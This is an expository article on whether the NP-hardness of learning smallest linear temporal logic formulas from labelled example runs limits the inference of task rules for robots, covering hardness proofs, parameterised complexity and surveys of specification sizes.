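# Does the NP-hardness of learning temporal logic formulas limit the inference of human task rules?

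## What is a temporal task rule, and how is one inferred from examples?

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for describing sequences of events, with statements such as that something eventually happens, that something never happens, or that one thing comes before another. Computer scientists adopted it in the late 1970s to reason about how programs behave, and it is still the standard language for doing so. People who train robots and other learning agents now also use it to write down what a task requires, and to infer the requirement from examples when nobody has written it down. The inference problem is usually to find the smallest formula that fits the examples. This problem is NP-hard, which means roughly that no known algorithm solves every instance quickly.

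### Why a single state is not enough

A delivery robot's owner may want it to pick up a parcel, then deliver it, and stay out of a restricted room throughout. Checking whether the robot did this requires looking at its whole run. A photograph of it standing empty-handed at the delivery point could show a robot that delivered the parcel, never collected one, or went through the restricted room on the way.

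This is awkward for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. In the standard model of the agent's surroundings, the Markov decision process, each reward depends only on the current state and action. Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996) argued in *Rewarding Behaviors* that this assumption is often inappropriate, especially for rewards. For example, *DeepDFA* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2026) uses a small game world where the agent must visit a pickaxe and a gem, in either order, before it reaches a door, and must never touch lava. The value of being at the door therefore depends on what the agent did earlier.

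State-by-state rewards can fail even when the task sounds trivial. Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017), in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, consider an agent that should reach a goal without ever touching a bad state. It has two actions. The first passes through a bad state for one step and then reaches the goal. The second reaches the goal cleanly with probability 1 − p, but with probability p the agent slips into a bad state and stays there forever. The second action is the right one, since the first always fails. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a penalty c for every step in a bad state, with each later step discounted by a factor of 0.8. It then prefers the second action only if c(1 − 5p) > 0.8p. With p = 0.1, any penalty above 0.16 is enough. With p = 0.3, the left side is negative for every positive penalty, so no penalty makes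 the agent choose the second action. This happens because the total penalty grows with each step in a bad state, although a single such step already means failure.

An ordinary reward can express such a rule if the state includes a bit that records whether the agent has already touched a bad state. A designer can add such bits by hand for one short rule, but this becomes tedious and error-prone as rules multiply. Temporal logic helps because, as Umili and colleagues explain, every formula of LTL on finite sequences translates into a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of memory states that reads events one at a time and ends in either an accepting or a rejecting state. The delivery rule needs four memory states: nothing picked up yet, picked up, delivered, and failed. *Do It for HER* (Olivieri, Gianola and Lasca, 2026) extends the approach by letting the basic facts in a formula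 be arithmetic conditions, so that a rule can apply to continuous quantities.

Much of the literature assumes that the rule is given, according to *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (2025). But writing a rule as a formula is hard, particularly for people without training in logic. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, point out that such people may still be able to judge whether a run was acceptable. If so, a program could infer the rule from their judgements.

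### Propositions, traces and operators

A proposition is a yes-or-no fact about one time step, such as "the robot is in the restricted room". A trace is a record of which propositions hold at each step of one run. For the delivery robot, let

- a = the robot picks up the parcel,
- b = it delivers,
- r = it enters the restricted room,
- e = nothing happens.

Exactly one of these holds at each step, so a run is a string of letters. For example, a·r·b is a pickup, then a visit to the restricted room, then a delivery. *Learning temporal formulas from examples is hard* (Mascle, Fijalkow and Lagarde, 2023) also uses one letter per step. In program verification, by contrast, several propositions can usually hold at once.

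LTL originally described infinite sequences, which suits an operating system that should never halt. An errand ends, though, so the version that matters here is LTLf, LTL on finite traces, whose standard reference is the 2013 paper by De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*. Formulas combine propositions with the ordinary connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then), plus four temporal operators. On a trace with steps 1 to n, their meaning at step i is:

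- **X φ** ("next"): there is a step i + 1, and φ is true there.
- **F φ** ("eventually"): φ is true at some step j with i ≤ j ≤ n.
- **G φ** ("always"): φ is true at every step j with i ≤ j ≤ n.
- **φ U ψ** ("until"): ψ is true at some step j with i ≤ j ≤ n, and φ is true at every step from i up to j − 1.

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at step 1. F φ is an abbreviation for true U φ, and G φ for ¬F¬φ.

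At the last step of a trace, X φ is false for every φ because there is no next step. So on a one-step trace, ¬X a ("it is not the case that a pickup comes next") is true, while X ¬a ("something other than a pickup comes next") is false. F and G include the present step, so if a and b could hold at the same moment, that moment alone would satisfy "a, and eventually b".

The owner's rule for the delivery robot is

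G¬r ∧ F(a ∧ F b).

The left half means that the robot never enters the restricted room. The right half means that at some step the robot picks up, and from that step on it eventually delivers. Littman and colleagues use the same form as the right half for a taxi's job of collecting a passenger and then dropping them off.

The formula allows more than it may seem to. It is true on b·a·b, where the robot makes a pointless delivery before the real one, and on a·a·b, where it picks up twice. An owner who objects to the double pickup needs a different rule, such as one that Roy and Huang work with. In the letters used here, that rule is G(a → X(¬a U b)), which means that after every pickup there is a delivery, with no other pickup in between. It is false on a·a·b, but true on e, where the robot does nothing, because the rule only restricts what happens after a pickup. A formula settles whether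 each of these behaviors is allowed, which an English sentence like "deliver what you pick up" leaves open.

LTLf cannot express some rules. It can define only the star-free regular languages, which exclude certain kinds of counting. For example, no single formula can express, for traces of every length, the rule that the robot makes an even number of deliveries.

### How big is a formula?

The size of a formula is the number of nodes in its syntax tree, which shows how the formula is built from its parts. Each occurrence of a letter, connective or operator is one node. In the target rule, G¬r has three nodes (G, ¬, r), F(a ∧ F b) has five (F, ∧, a, F, b), and the ∧ that joins them is one more, so the rule has size nine.

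Some papers measure size differently, so numbers from different papers may not be comparable. *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?*, a survey by Neider and Roy (2025), counts distinct subformulas, so a part that appears twice is counted once. Its example (p U G q) ∨ X(G q) has size six by that measure and eight as a tree, because G q occurs twice. In extreme cases the tree is exponentially larger. Roy and Huang count tree nodes but treat a negated proposition such as ¬r as one node, which would reduce the delivery rule's size to eight. Counting distinct subformulas leaves it at nine, because nothing in the rule repeats.

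### The passive learning problem

Suppose the owner can't write the formula but is willing to label four runs. Two are acceptable, a·b and e·a·b. Two are not, b·a and a·r·b. A finite set of labelled traces like this is a sample, and a formula is consistent with the sample if it is true on every positive trace and false on every negative one. The target had better be consistent, and it is:

| Trace | Label | G¬r | F(a ∧ F b) | Target rule |
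|---|---|---|---|---|
| a·b | positive | true | true | true |
| e·a·b | positive | true | true | true |
| b·a | negative | true | false | false |
| a·r·b | negative | false | true | false |

In b·a, the only pickup is at step 2 and no delivery follows it, so the right half fails. In a·r·b, the robot picks up and then delivers, but step 2 violates the left half.

The learner receives only a fixed sample of labeled traces. The task is called "passive" because the learner can't request more labels. In *Learning Linear Temporal Properties*, Neider and Gavran (2018) defined the task as finding a smallest formula consistent with the sample, called a minimal formula here, and most later work has followed that definition. They stated it for infinite traces that eventually repeat, but it is the same for finite traces. They note that several formulas with different meanings may tie for smallest, and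 any of them satisfies their definition.

Researchers usually give two reasons for seeking the smallest formula. One is that a person is supposed to read the result, and long formulas are harder to understand. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (2026) goes further and lets the learner get a set fraction of the labels wrong, on the grounds that a larger formula with no errors would be harder to understand and so less useful.

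The other reason is overfitting, where a learner memorises its examples and misses the pattern behind them. Without a limit on size, it is easy to build a formula that fits the examples. For any positive trace and any negative trace, a learner can find the first step where they differ and write a formula that describes the positive trace at that step. The traces a·b and a·r·b first differ at step 2, so X b distinguishes them. The learner does this for one positive trace against every negative trace and joins the results with ∧, then repeats the process for each positive trace and joins those results with ∨. The resulting formula is consistent with any sample in which no trace has both labels. But it is, as Neider and Roy put it, only an enumeration of differences that fails to generalise to the temporal pattern. The requirement for a smallest formula is meant to exclude such lists.

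### P, NP and the worst case

Some problems seem much harder to solve than to check. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) gives the example of Sudoku, where filling in the grid can be painstaking but checking a completed one takes seconds. Complexity theory makes this precise by measuring how running time grows with the length of the input. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length, such as its square or cube. NP, which includes all of P, is the class of yes-or-no problems where every "yes" has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time.

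A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. If it also belongs to NP, it is NP-complete. Tens of thousands of problems are NP-complete. One is deciding whether a social network contains a given number of people who are all friends with each other. Another, called SAT, is deciding whether some choice of true and false for its variables makes a given logical formula true. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, which would mean that no NP-complete problem has a polynomial-time algorithm, but nobody has proved it.

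Formula learning becomes a problem of this kind when it is posed as a yes-or-no question, which is whether a given sample has a consistent formula of size at most k. Checking a proposed formula is easy. You start from its smallest parts and mark, for each part, the steps of each trace where it is true. The delivery rule has nine parts and the four traces have ten steps in total, so the check takes ninety entries. Finding a formula is harder because the number of candidates grows exponentially with k. The problem is NP-complete for almost all the standard fragments of LTL, which are versions restricted to a chosen set of operators, according to the summary in *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples* (2026).

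NP-hardness concerns the worst case, where an algorithm's running time at a given input length is its time on the slowest input of that length. If P ≠ NP, every algorithm that always answers correctly is slow on some inputs. NP-hardness doesn't establish how common those inputs are, or whether they resemble anything a robot's owner would produce. SAT is the classic NP-complete problem, yet Neider and Gavran remark that modern solvers can handle formulas with millions of variables. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that P ≠ NP could be true while solvers work fine on the problems people care about.

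Does the hardness matter in practice when the rule is as short as the delivery rule and the labels come from a person? If it does, a learner can stop at a consistent formula that isn't the smallest, but we then need to know what is lost by doing so. Even with faster computers, we would still need to find out how often the smallest formula consistent with the four traces is the rule the owner had in mind.

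## What exactly is NP-hard, and does it stay hard when the rule is small?

Finding the smallest formula that fits the sample is NP-hard, although finding any formula that fits is easy. When the rule is short, the difficulty depends mostly on how many propositions it could be about. A computer can try every small formula if there are only a handful of propositions, but with hundreds there is probably no method that is always quick, even for rules of modest size.

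### Fitting the examples is easy

A learner can write down the list of differences from the previous section in very little time. Let φ(u, v) be the part of it that tells a positive trace u from a negative trace v at step d, the first step where they differ. If u has the letter c at that step, φ(u, v) is X…X c, with d − 1 copies of X. If u has already ended and v has c there, it is ¬X…X c. With ⋀ᵥ for the conjunction over all negative traces and ⋁ᵤ for the disjunction over all positive ones, the whole list is

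⋁ᵤ ⋀ᵥ φ(u, v).

The whole formula is true on every positive trace u, because every φ(u, v) in u's part of the disjunction is true on u. It is false on every negative trace v, because each part of the disjunction contains a φ(u, v) that is false on v.

For the delivery robot's four labelled runs, the pieces are:

- a·b against b·a: they differ at step 1, which gives a.
- a·b against a·r·b: they differ at step 2, which gives X b.
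- e·a·b against either negative trace: they differ at step 1, which gives e.

After dropping a repeated e, the result is (a ∧ X b) ∨ e. Neider and Roy print the two connectives the other way round, with the conjunction over positive traces outside and the disjunction over negative traces inside. That version gives (a ∨ X b) ∧ e, which is false on the positive trace a·b.

With p positive and q negative traces of at most ℓ steps, each φ(u, v) has at most ℓ + 1 nodes, so the whole formula has at most pq(ℓ + 2) − 1 nodes. For ten traces of each kind, each with fifty steps, the formula has at most 5,199 nodes. A formula of that length is too long for a person to read, but a computer can write it instantly. On the four delivery traces, the formula has six nodes, three fewer than the owner's rule. It is still a bad rule, because it accepts any run that starts with a pause, even if the robot then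 heads straight for the restricted room.

The construction needs negation when a positive trace stops before a negative one does. Without negation, there may be no consistent formula. Mascle and colleagues prove that if a negation-free formula built from F, G, X, ∧ and ∨ is true on a trace, it stays true when the last letter repeats, so no such formula is true on a·b and false on a·b·b. With all five operators available, a consistent formula exists unless some negative trace is a positive trace with its last letter repeated, which a program can check quickly.

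So "is there a consistent formula?" is an easy question. "Is there a consistent formula of size at most k?" is the hard one.

### Which operators make the smallest formula hard to find?

Before work on learning temporal logic formulas began, Gold showed in 1978 that it is NP-hard to find the smallest deterministic finite automaton consistent with a sample. Formulas might be easier to learn than automata, because their syntax gives the search more structure. *The Complexity of Learning Linear Temporal Formulas from Examples* (2021), by Fijalkow and Lagarde, began the study of whether they are, and showed that the learning problem is NP-complete for three fragments of LTL.

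Mascle and colleagues then settled the question for all 32 fragments that can be built from F, G, X, ∧ and ∨, without negation or until. The answer depends on whether the fragment contains one of four pairs of operators and, in one case, also on whether the set of letters is fixed in advance or can grow with the sample.

| Operators allowed | Fixed set of letters | Set of letters grows with the input |
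|---|---|---|
| At least one of the pairs {X, ∧}, {X, ∨}, {F, ∧}, {G, ∨} | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Exactly F and ∨ | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Any other selection | polynomial time | polynomial time |

The NP-complete entries in the middle column already hold with two or three letters.

The easy fragments are easy because their formulas reduce to a few standard forms. If the learner may use only F, G and X, it can move every X to the front and reduce FF to F and GG to G. On a finite trace, any mixture of F and G applied to a letter means that the trace ends with that letter. This leaves four forms for each letter and each number of leading X's: the letter alone, with F, with G, or with both. For traces of at most ℓ steps, there are therefore at most 4·|Σ|·ℓ formulas to try, where |Σ| is the number of letters. With five letters and fifty steps, that is 1,000 candidates.

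These fragments can't express much, though. Any rule of the form "do this, and later do that", such as the right half of the delivery rule, F(a ∧ F b), needs both F and ∧. The left half, G¬r, needs a negated letter. Allowing negated letters doesn't remove the hardness, since the proofs for {F, ∧} and {G, ∨} still work with them. The rules a robot's owner is likely to want are therefore in the hard part of the table.

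### From hitting sets to formulas

We can prove that a problem is NP-hard by showing that a fast algorithm for it would also give a fast way to solve a problem already known to be NP-hard. Most of the proofs here start from the hitting set problem. Its input is a number k and a list of sets T₁, …, Tₙ, each containing some of the numbers from 1 to m. The task is to decide whether at most k numbers can "hit" every set, meaning that each set contains at least one of them. For example, if the sets are {1, 2, 3}, {2, 4} and {1, 4}, no single number is in all three, but 1 and 4 together hit them all. Karp showed in 1972 that the problem is NP-complete.

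Mascle and colleagues turn it into a formula-learning problem as follows, here with a robot added. There are m shelves. The letter cᵢ means that the robot stops at shelf i, and e means that nothing happens. Each set Tⱼ becomes one positive trace with m steps. At step i the robot stops at shelf i if i is in Tⱼ, and otherwise does nothing. There is a single negative trace, in which the robot does nothing for all m steps. The three example sets give this sample:

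| Source | Label | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| {1, 2, 3} | positive | c₁·c₂·c₃·e |
| {2, 4} | positive | e·c₂·e·c₄ |
| {1, 4} | positive | c₁·e·e·c₄ |
| none | negative | e·e·e·e |

The claim is that k or fewer numbers can hit every set if and only if a formula of size 2k or less is consistent with the sample.

For one direction of the proof, given a hitting set H, let the formula be F followed by the disjunction of the letters cᵢ for every i in H. If H = {1, 4}, the formula is F(c₁ ∨ c₄), which means that the robot eventually stops at shelf 1 or shelf 4. The formula is true on every positive trace because H hits every set, and false on the negative trace because the robot never stops anywhere. If H has k numbers, the formula has k letters, k − 1 disjunctions and one F, which makes 2k nodes.

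For the other direction, suppose a consistent formula has size at most 2k. Each operator joins at most two parts, so a formula with L letters has at least 2L − 1 nodes, and this one therefore has at most k letters. Let H be the set of numbers i for which cᵢ appears in the formula. H has at most k members, and we still have to show that it hits every set.

Suppose H misses some set Tⱼ. Then the formula mentions none of the shelves visited in the trace for Tⱼ. The only letter the formula and this trace share is e, and wherever the trace has an e, the negative trace has one too. So any letter of the formula that is true at some step of the positive trace is also true at that step of the negative trace. The two traces have the same length, and F, G, X, ∧ and ∨ all preserve this relationship, so it holds for every part of the formula, including the whole. But then the formula is also true on the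 negative trace, which contradicts its consistency. So H hits every set.

A program can write out the traces in polynomial time. A learner that could always find the smallest formula in polynomial time would therefore let us solve the hitting set problem, and so every other problem in NP, in polynomial time.

In a variant closer to the jobs people give robots, the learner can use only F and ∧ and gets a single positive trace, e·c₁·c₂·…·cₘ, in which the robot visits every shelf in order. Each set Tⱼ becomes a negative trace in which the robot skips the shelves in Tⱼ. For the example sets, the negative traces are e·c₄, e·c₁·c₃ and e·c₂·c₃. The formula F(c₁ ∧ F c₄) means "visit shelf 1 and later shelf 4", which has the same form as "pick up, then deliver". It is true on the full tour and false on the other three. In general, a hitting set of size k corresponds to a formula of size 3k − 1 that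 names k shelves in order. The learner has to work out which few stops on a long tour matter, given some tours that failed because the robot skipped at least one of those stops.

### Negation, until and several propositions at once

The first of these two reductions fails if the learner may use negation. The formula F¬e, "at some step something happens", has only three nodes and is consistent with the sample in the table, however large the smallest hitting set is. This doesn't make learning with negation easy, but the hardness proof needs different traces.

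*The Complexity of Learning LTL, CTL and ATL Formulas* (Bordais, Neider and Roy, 2025) gives a reduction from the hitting set problem. In its setting, several propositions can hold at the same step. Each number i has two propositions, aᵢ and bᵢ. Each set Tⱼ becomes a positive trace with a single state that repeats forever, where aᵢ holds if i is in Tⱼ and bᵢ holds if it isn't. In the negative trace, all the bᵢ hold and none of the aᵢ do. The hitting set {1, 4} gives the formula a₁ ∨ a₄, and a hitting set of k numbers gives a formula of size 2k − 1.

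Negation does not help. If a formula mentions neither aᵢ nor bᵢ for any i in Tⱼ, then the trace for Tⱼ and the negative trace agree on every proposition in the formula, so it has the same truth value on both, whatever operators it uses. The argument does not depend on time, because nothing changes in these traces, and they could be finite traces with one step. The difficulty is entirely in choosing which propositions to mention.

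Bordais and colleagues prove that any one binary operator is enough to make the problem NP-hard, whatever unary operators accompany it. They cover fourteen binary operators, ten logical and four temporal. Until needs a separate proof with longer traces, because φ U ψ means the same as ψ on a trace that never changes. Operators such as "if and only if" also need a separate proof, because the truth of a chain of them depends on whether the number of false operands is odd or even. *Learning Temporal Properties is NP-hard*, an earlier paper by the same three researchers (Bordais, Neider and Roy, 2023), uses a proof that starts from a version of SAT. That proof has to show that any small enough formula, even one full of temporal operators, implies a simple disjunction that gives a truth value for each variable. The later proof is much simpler because it starts from the hitting set problem and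 only has to recover a set of numbers from the formula.

The two groups define the learning problem differently, and the full version of the later work, Bordais, Neider and Roy (2024), in *The Complexity of Learning Temporal Properties*, discusses most of the differences:

| | Mascle and colleagues | Bordais and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Traces | finite | infinite, eventually repeating |
| Propositions true at each step | exactly one | any number |
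| Set of letters or propositions | fixed, or part of the input | part of the input |
| Negation and until | excluded | included |
| Formula size | nodes of the syntax tree | distinct subformulas |
| Size limit k | written in binary | written in unary |

Some of these choices affect whether the problem is NP-hard. If ∨ is the only operator and exactly one proposition holds at each step, the smallest formula is easy to find. Its truth depends only on the first letter of each trace, so the learner lists the first letters of the positive traces and checks that no negative trace starts with one of them. When several propositions can hold at once, the same problem is NP-hard, as the one-state traces show.

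The way the size limit is written mostly affects the proof that the problem belongs to NP. In binary, 1,024 takes eleven digits, but a formula of size 1,024 has 1,024 nodes. A proposed formula could then be exponentially longer than the input, and reading it would take too long. Mascle and colleagues rule this out for all their fragments by proving that whenever a consistent formula exists, one of polynomial size exists. They leave open whether this remains true with the until operator. In unary, the limit 1,024 takes 1,024 marks, so a formula within the limit can't be exponentially longer than the input.

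Bordais and colleagues also found an easy version of the problem. It fixes in advance the number of binary operators that a formula may contain, and allows only Boolean ones such as ∧ and →, not until. The learner may still use as many F's, G's, X's and negations as the size limit permits. An algorithm can solve this version in logarithmic space, and therefore in polynomial time, because of the collapse described above. Only unary operators can appear between one binary operator and the next, and every string of them reduces to some number of X's followed by at most two operators drawn from F and G, with perhaps a negation. This leaves few strings to choose from, and a fixed number of binary operators can combine them in only polynomially many ways.

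The delivery rule, G¬r ∧ F(a ∧ F b), qualifies because it has two binary operators, both ∧. The rule that forbids a second pickup before a delivery, G(a → X(¬a U b)), doesn't qualify because it contains until. Bordais and colleagues conjecture that allowing a fixed number of untils would make no difference.

The polynomial's exponent grows with the number of binary operators, however, so the polynomial-time guarantee is of little practical use unless that number is very small.

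### Small rules about a few things

If the set of letters is small and fixed and the intended rule is short, a learner can try every formula in order of size. Mascle and colleagues describe the obvious method, which starts with the single letters and builds larger formulas by putting an operator in front of a stored formula or between two stored formulas. The program works out where each new formula is true from the stored truth values of its parts. The first formula that is true at step 1 of every positive trace and false at step 1 of every negative trace is a minimal formula.

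To bound the running time, they count formulas generously. A tree with at most k nodes, each with at most two children, can have at most 4ᵏ shapes. Each node carries either a letter or one of the five operators, so there are at most (|Σ| + 5)ᵏ ways to label it. That makes at most (4|Σ| + 20)ᵏ formulas. For each one, the program fills in a table with an entry for every step of every trace. With n traces of at most ℓ steps, the running time is therefore proportional to at most

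(4|Σ| + 20)ᵏ · n · ℓ,

plus a small term for reading the alphabet. With five letters, the base is 4·5 + 20 = 40.

The bound is large even for short rules, but it far exceeds the number of formulas because most of the labellings it counts aren't formulas, such as a tree with a letter where an operator should be. The exact number follows from a recurrence: a formula with s nodes is either one of three unary operators applied to a formula with s − 1 nodes, or one of two binary operators applied to two formulas with s − 1 nodes in total.

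| Largest size k | Bound 40ᵏ | Actual number of formulas |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 102 million | 4,805 |
| 8 | 6.6 trillion | 1,995,000 |
| 10 | 10 quadrillion | about 126 million |

With twenty traces of fifty steps each, n · ℓ is 1,000. Based on the bound, searching up to size 8 could require 6.6 × 10¹⁵ table entries, but based on the actual number of formulas, it requires about two billion. Many of these formulas are also equivalent, such as FF a and F a, and a well-designed program would skip the repeats.

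The owner's delivery rule also uses negation, which is not among those five operators. With ¬, X, F, G, ∧, ∨ and U all allowed, there are about 48 million formulas of size nine or less over the rule's four-letter alphabet, and the delivery rule is one of them. The four labelled runs have ten steps in total, so testing every formula takes under half a billion table entries. An ordinary computer can easily do this, so the NP-hardness of the general problem does not prevent finding a minimal formula for this sample.

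Trace length matters much less than rule size, because the running time grows only in proportion to ℓ. If the robot's runs have 500 steps instead of 50, the search takes ten times as long. Adding a single node to the rule increases the time by nearly as much, because with five letters each extra node multiplies the number of formulas by about eight at these sizes, and by a little over nine as the size grows. At size 20 there are roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ formulas, too many for plain enumeration whether the traces are long or short.

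So length alone doesn't make a task difficult. "Never enter the restricted room" has three nodes whether the run lasts ten steps or ten thousand. Rules that refer to exact times are the exception. "Deliver at step 40" needs 39 X's, so its size grows with the step number.

Parameterised complexity studies problems like this one, where one feature of the input is small even though the rest may be large. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable in k if some algorithm solves it in time f(k) times a power of the input length that does not depend on k. The function f can grow very fast. When the set of letters is fixed, the enumeration bound has this form, because it is exponential in k and linear in the number and length of the traces.

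The problem is still NP-hard with two or three letters. Enumeration handles small formulas, so the hard samples must have only large consistent formulas, as the samples in the proofs do. For the fragment with X and ∧, Mascle and colleagues use traces over two letters in which each position stands for one of the available choices. One negative trace differs from the positive trace only at the last step, so every consistent formula needs enough X's to reach that step. If there are 30 choices, the formula must have more than 30 nodes.

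Their construction for G and ∨, which uses three letters, produces much larger formulas. It turns a hitting set problem with m numbers and limit k into a question about formulas of size k(12m² + 8m − 2) − 1. For example, asking whether two numbers out of ten can hit every set becomes a question about formulas of size 2,555. A robot's owner is unlikely to have a rule that long in mind. So with a fixed alphabet, we can conclude little from these hardness proofs about rules the size of the delivery rule.

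### Small rules about many things

Enumeration is slower, however, when there are many propositions, because the number of letters appears in the base of its bound. For a fixed k, the running time grows like |Σ|ᵏ. This is polynomial for each k, but the exponent rises with k, which fixed-parameter tractability doesn't allow.

If the robot in the earlier example has 1,000 shelves to choose from, a formula saying that it eventually stops at one of five particular shelves has ten nodes. There are about 8 trillion formulas of this shape, one for each way to choose five shelves out of 1,000. With five letters, there were only 126 million formulas of size ten or less, counting all shapes.

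A cleverer algorithm might avoid trying them all. Mascle and colleagues list the parameterised complexity of formula learning as an open question, including the case where the size of the formula is fixed. But when the alphabet can grow, their reduction from hitting set already implies that this case is hard for the complexity class W[2], because hitting set is W[2]-hard with the number k as its parameter. W[2]-hard problems are widely believed not to be fixed-parameter tractable. As with P ≠ NP, people believe this because many researchers have looked for efficient algorithms and found none.

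The reduction takes polynomial time and turns a hitting set problem with limit k into a learning problem with size limit 2k. Because the new limit depends only on k, if formula learning were fixed-parameter tractable in formula size, hitting set would be too. Learning is therefore W[2]-hard in formula size when the alphabet is part of the input.

The shelf argument applies to formulas without negation. For formulas with negation and until, the one-state traces of Bordais and colleagues lead to the same conclusion, with size limit 2k − 1, as long as several propositions can hold at once. Those formulas have only k − 1 binary operators. So in the case that Bordais and colleagues showed to be polynomial, the exponent probably has to grow with the number of binary operators.

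The two situations compare as follows:

| | Few propositions, fixed in advance | Many propositions, number grows with the input |
|---|---|---|
| Large rules | NP-hard for most fragments | NP-hard for most fragments |
| Small rules | fixed-parameter tractable in k | W[2]-hard in k |

A short rule can therefore still be hard to find if the learner doesn't know roughly what it might be about. If someone has already decided that pickups, deliveries and the restricted room are the relevant facts, most of the difficulty is gone before the search begins. But if the robot logs a thousand sensor readings at every step and the owner's rule could concern any of them, finding the relevant ones can be hard even when the rule mentions only five.

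W[2]-hardness is still a worst-case result, and the worst case here also requires many examples. In the reduction, each set to be hit becomes one positive trace. If the owner labels only ten positive runs, there are ten sets, and a program can record the fewest numbers needed to hit every set in each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. With 1,000 propositions, this takes about a million updates and yields the smallest hitting set. For samples of this form, the problem is therefore hard only with both many propositions and many labelled runs.

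This shortcut works for hitting set, but it doesn't automatically extend to every formula-learning problem. Mascle and colleagues also leave open whether having few traces makes learning easier in general. They show that having only one positive trace isn't enough to make it easy, since the problem that uses the full tour of shelves is NP-hard with a single positive trace and many negative ones.

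## How large are the rules people give for long tasks?

Most individual requirements that people write in temporal logic are small, often with five nodes or fewer. A long task usually combines several requirements, and each subgoal adds about three nodes to the formula. A chore with nine subgoals needs about 26 nodes, nearly three times as many as the delivery rule, even without counting the requirements its owner took for granted. So assuming a small formula is fair for a single prohibition but doubtful for an afternoon's housework.

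### Single requirements

Engineers write requirements in temporal logic so that a program can check whether a system meets them. Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett (1999), in *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification*, collected 555 such requirements from at least 35 sources, for systems including communication protocols, avionics and databases. They searched published papers, wrote to researchers and mailing lists, and added projects from two runs of Dwyer's graduate course. They compared each requirement by hand with eight patterns, and 511 (92%) fit.

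Three patterns dominated. "Response", where q must follow every p, had 245 examples. "Universality" (p always holds) had 119, and "absence" (p never holds) had 85. Together they make up 81% of the collection. Each requirement also has a scope, which is the part of the run where it applies, and for 438 of the 555 the scope was the whole run. The five most common patterns with that scope are:

| Pattern | Meaning | Formula | Size | Number in the survey |
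|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response | q follows every p | G(p → F q) | 5 | 241 |
| Universality | p always holds | G p | 2 | 110 |
| Absence | p never holds | G¬p | 3 | 41 |
| Precedence | p never holds before q has | G¬p ∨ (¬p U q) | 8 | 25 |
| Existence | p holds at some point | F p | 2 | 12 |

Apart from precedence, these patterns have at most five nodes each, and they cover 404 requirements, or 73% of the collection.

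*Specifying Temporal Patterns*, a 2001 page about the verification tool Bandera, gives larger figures for this survey. It reports over 600 requirements, of which over 94% fit a pattern and over 70% were universality or response. Those two patterns make up 66% in the 1999 paper. The larger figures probably include later additions, because the project's web page, *Survey of Property Specifications*, says the researchers were still collecting requirements. The 1999 paper is the better source because it breaks its total down by pattern and scope.

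The sizes in the table are minimums, because p and q can stand for combinations of facts. One requirement in the collection is that after someone presses a landing button, the lift arrives at that floor with its doors open. In LTL this is G(p → F(q ∧ r)), which has seven nodes.

Narrower scopes make formulas larger. Suppose the delivery robot may enter the restricted room, but not while it is carrying a parcel. This is absence "between" a pickup and a delivery, and the template in *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, the project's list of formulas, gives

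G((a ∧ ¬b ∧ F b) → (¬r U b)).

The condition before the arrow has seven nodes (a, ¬, b, F, b and two ∧'s), the part after it has four (U, ¬, r, b), and G and → bring the total to 13. The corresponding template for response has 20 nodes. Only 29 of the 555 requirements had a "between" scope.

A short English sentence can require a much larger formula. Dwyer and colleagues give the example of a lift that may arrive at a floor at most twice between a call from that floor and the doors opening there. Their formula has 40 nodes, although it mentions only three propositions. Many of its parts are repeated, so it has only 20 distinct subformulas. The survey contains only one requirement of this type.

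People may want larger rules than the survey shows, because they seem to write larger ones when writing them gets easier. The three researchers, their collaborators and their students had written 304 of the requirements, 165 before the pattern system existed and 139 after. Only 5% of the earlier requirements had a scope narrower than the whole run, compared with 33% of the later ones. Some of the more complex patterns, such as chains of several events, appeared only in the later group. However, this comparison isn't an experiment, and people who had just invented a set of templates may have been keen to use them.

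The later group also raises the overall share to 92%, because all 139 of its requirements fit a pattern. Without them, the share is 89% (372 of 416), so the main result hardly changes.

### Requirements for robots

Software requirements may not be representative of the rules people give for errands. For *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions*, Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues (2019) selected 306 papers on robot movement from five years of publications at four major robotics venues, and extracted 245 mission requirements written in English. They used these to build a catalogue of 22 patterns for visiting places, avoiding them, and reacting to events. The owner's delivery rule, G¬r ∧ F(a ∧ F b), combines two of these patterns, global avoidance and sequenced visit.

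Many of the other patterns are just as small. "When p happens, do q at once" is G(p → q), with four nodes. Counting makes formulas larger. "Enter the room at least three times" is F(p ∧ X F(p ∧ X F p)), with ten nodes, and every further visit adds four. A rule that a robot patrols two places in strict alternation has 29 nodes in Menghi and colleagues' version, and 37 if the robot may stay in one place for several steps in a row.

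They then tested the catalogue on 436 requirements from two robot programming tools, and it could express 370 of them (85%). They also tested it on 1,251 formulas, nearly all from one of those tools, Spectra, and it matched 1,154 (92%). The second figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because at first only 424 of the 1,216 Spectra formulas fit the catalogue, and most of the rest fit only after the researchers added new variants of their patterns. The formulas are short partly because Spectra accepts only a few forms of rule, such as conditions on the current and next step.

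Space missions fit the existing patterns less well. Etumi, Taylor and Farrell (2025), in *Towards A Catalogue of Requirement Patterns for Space Robotic Missions*, took 116 requirements from 14 sources, including documents on a Mars rover and on robots that fly inside the International Space Station. Only 41 fit a robot pattern as it stood. Another 52 were variants, often because the requirement applied only in a particular operating mode. They added five new patterns, most of them small. For example, "Stay out of two zones while moving" is G(p → (¬q ∧ ¬r)), which has eight nodes.

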